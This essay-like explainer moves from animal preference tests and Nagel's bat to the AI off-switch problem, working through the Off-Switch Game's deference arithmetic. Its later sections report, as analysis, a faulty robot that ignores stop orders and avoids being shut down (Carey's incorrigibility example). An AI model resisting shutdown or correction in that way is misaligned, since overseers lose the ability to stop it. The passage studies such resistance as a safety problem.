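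*The welfare of fur-farmed mink* links choice to feeling through the stated assumption that pleasure plays a key role in motivating choices. That is plausible, but wanting something doesn't always mean enjoying it. Some people with addictions go to great lengths to get a drug they no longer enjoy. A preference test also ranks only the options offered, and animals sometimes choose things that harm them, as when a dog eats chocolate.

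### Hanging upside down in an attic

Even perfect preference tests would not show what it is like to be the animal tested, which is the question Thomas Nagel raised in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). He held that a creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats presumably have experiences, but many of them navigate by echolocation, a sense quite unlike any of ours. You can imagine having webbed arms and spending the day upside down in an attic, but Nagel objected that this shows only what it would be like for *you* to behave like a bat. He wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and we have only human experience to draw on when we try to imagine that.

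Thomas Nagel thought that we could not learn what it is like to be a bat even from a complete account of its brain, since that account would describe the bat from outside. Daniel Dennett replied that we can learn more about bats' experience than Nagel allowed by studying what they can detect and what they care about. Such research can certainly rule out some experiences. For example, if a bat cannot detect the difference between two surfaces, they cannot feel different to it.

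The same problem arises between people. Eyal and colleagues note that walking around a room in a blindfold is a poor way for a sighted person to learn what lifelong blindness is like. Unlike a bat, however, a blind person can correct the sighted person's mistaken impression.

Nagel thought we could believe that bats feel some kinds of pain, fear and hunger, though we cannot conceive of exactly what these are like for them. This limited understanding may be enough for many purposes. Someone looking after an injured bat can treat its wing and let it choose between a warm box and a cool one without knowing what echolocation is like.

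### When to let someone else decide

Besides choosing between boxes, a person can stop a helper who is about to make a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a helper should let her do so. The helper in the paper is a robot whose only goal is to do what is good for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and let her decide whether to allow it.

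Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth +1 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Switching off is worth 0. If she knows which it is, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The robot's options are then worth, on average:

- acting: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2
- switching off: 0
- deferring to her: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The robot does best by deferring to the human, even though it thinks the plan is probably good, because her decision gives it information about what she wants. It would learn nothing about her wishes from an off switch tripped by lightning.

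Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.6 − *e*, which is better than acting if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the plan is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and deferring is worth *p* − *e*. It should defer when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, when she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

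Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether its plan is good. A robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer to her if she might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the robot estimates the human's preferences from signals she sends. Sometimes a robot should not defer. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off.

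A constant error rate is unrealistic, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the chance that the human allows a plan worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means she errs more often. If β is 0.5, she is wrong about 12% of the time when the plan is worth 1 or −1, but only about 0.25% of the time when it is worth 3 or −3. The robot then has more reason to defer to her on the decisions that matter most.

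*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a robot that is unsure what a person wants might still not defer to them. It might not value learning, since some ways of making decisions don't treat free information as worth having. Or it might value learning but doubt that it would learn the person's actual preferences.

### A robot with a sign error

The robot also relies on its own estimates of *p* and *e*, which may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a programmer's mistake. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. Nine in ten robots have the correct values. The tenth has a plus sign instead of a minus, so it calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54.

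This robot is unsure what the human wants, and it treats her orders as evidence. But under both possibilities it considers, the risky plan is better than the safe one and better than shutting down. So when she tells it to stop, it updates its beliefs and carries on. No order can correct it, because the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. A faulty robot meets the −50 case in 5% of games, which lowers the human's average score by 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so her average score is negative whatever orders she gives.

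Carey then considers a robot that has to shut down when told to, whatever it believes. The human can order the safe plan, and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. The human gets 1 from the nine good robots and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the point where the human can stop it if it can find a way around. Rewarding shutdown doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough reward makes even the good robots shut down when they should be working. Carey has no complete solution, but argues that obedience to a stop command should depend on one small part that people can check, rather than on all of the robot's beliefs being right.

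*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more general objection. Robots of this kind are uncertain which utility function a person has, but their design assumes that a utility function is the right way to represent her. Levinas would presumably have said that she exceeds this representation too. A command to stop can still work even if the robot's whole picture of her is wrong.

People use such commands with one another. A dentist may tell a patient to raise a hand if it hurts, and stop drilling whenever the hand goes up. She has to watch the hand, but she doesn't need to know what the pain is like or agree that the tooth ought to hurt.
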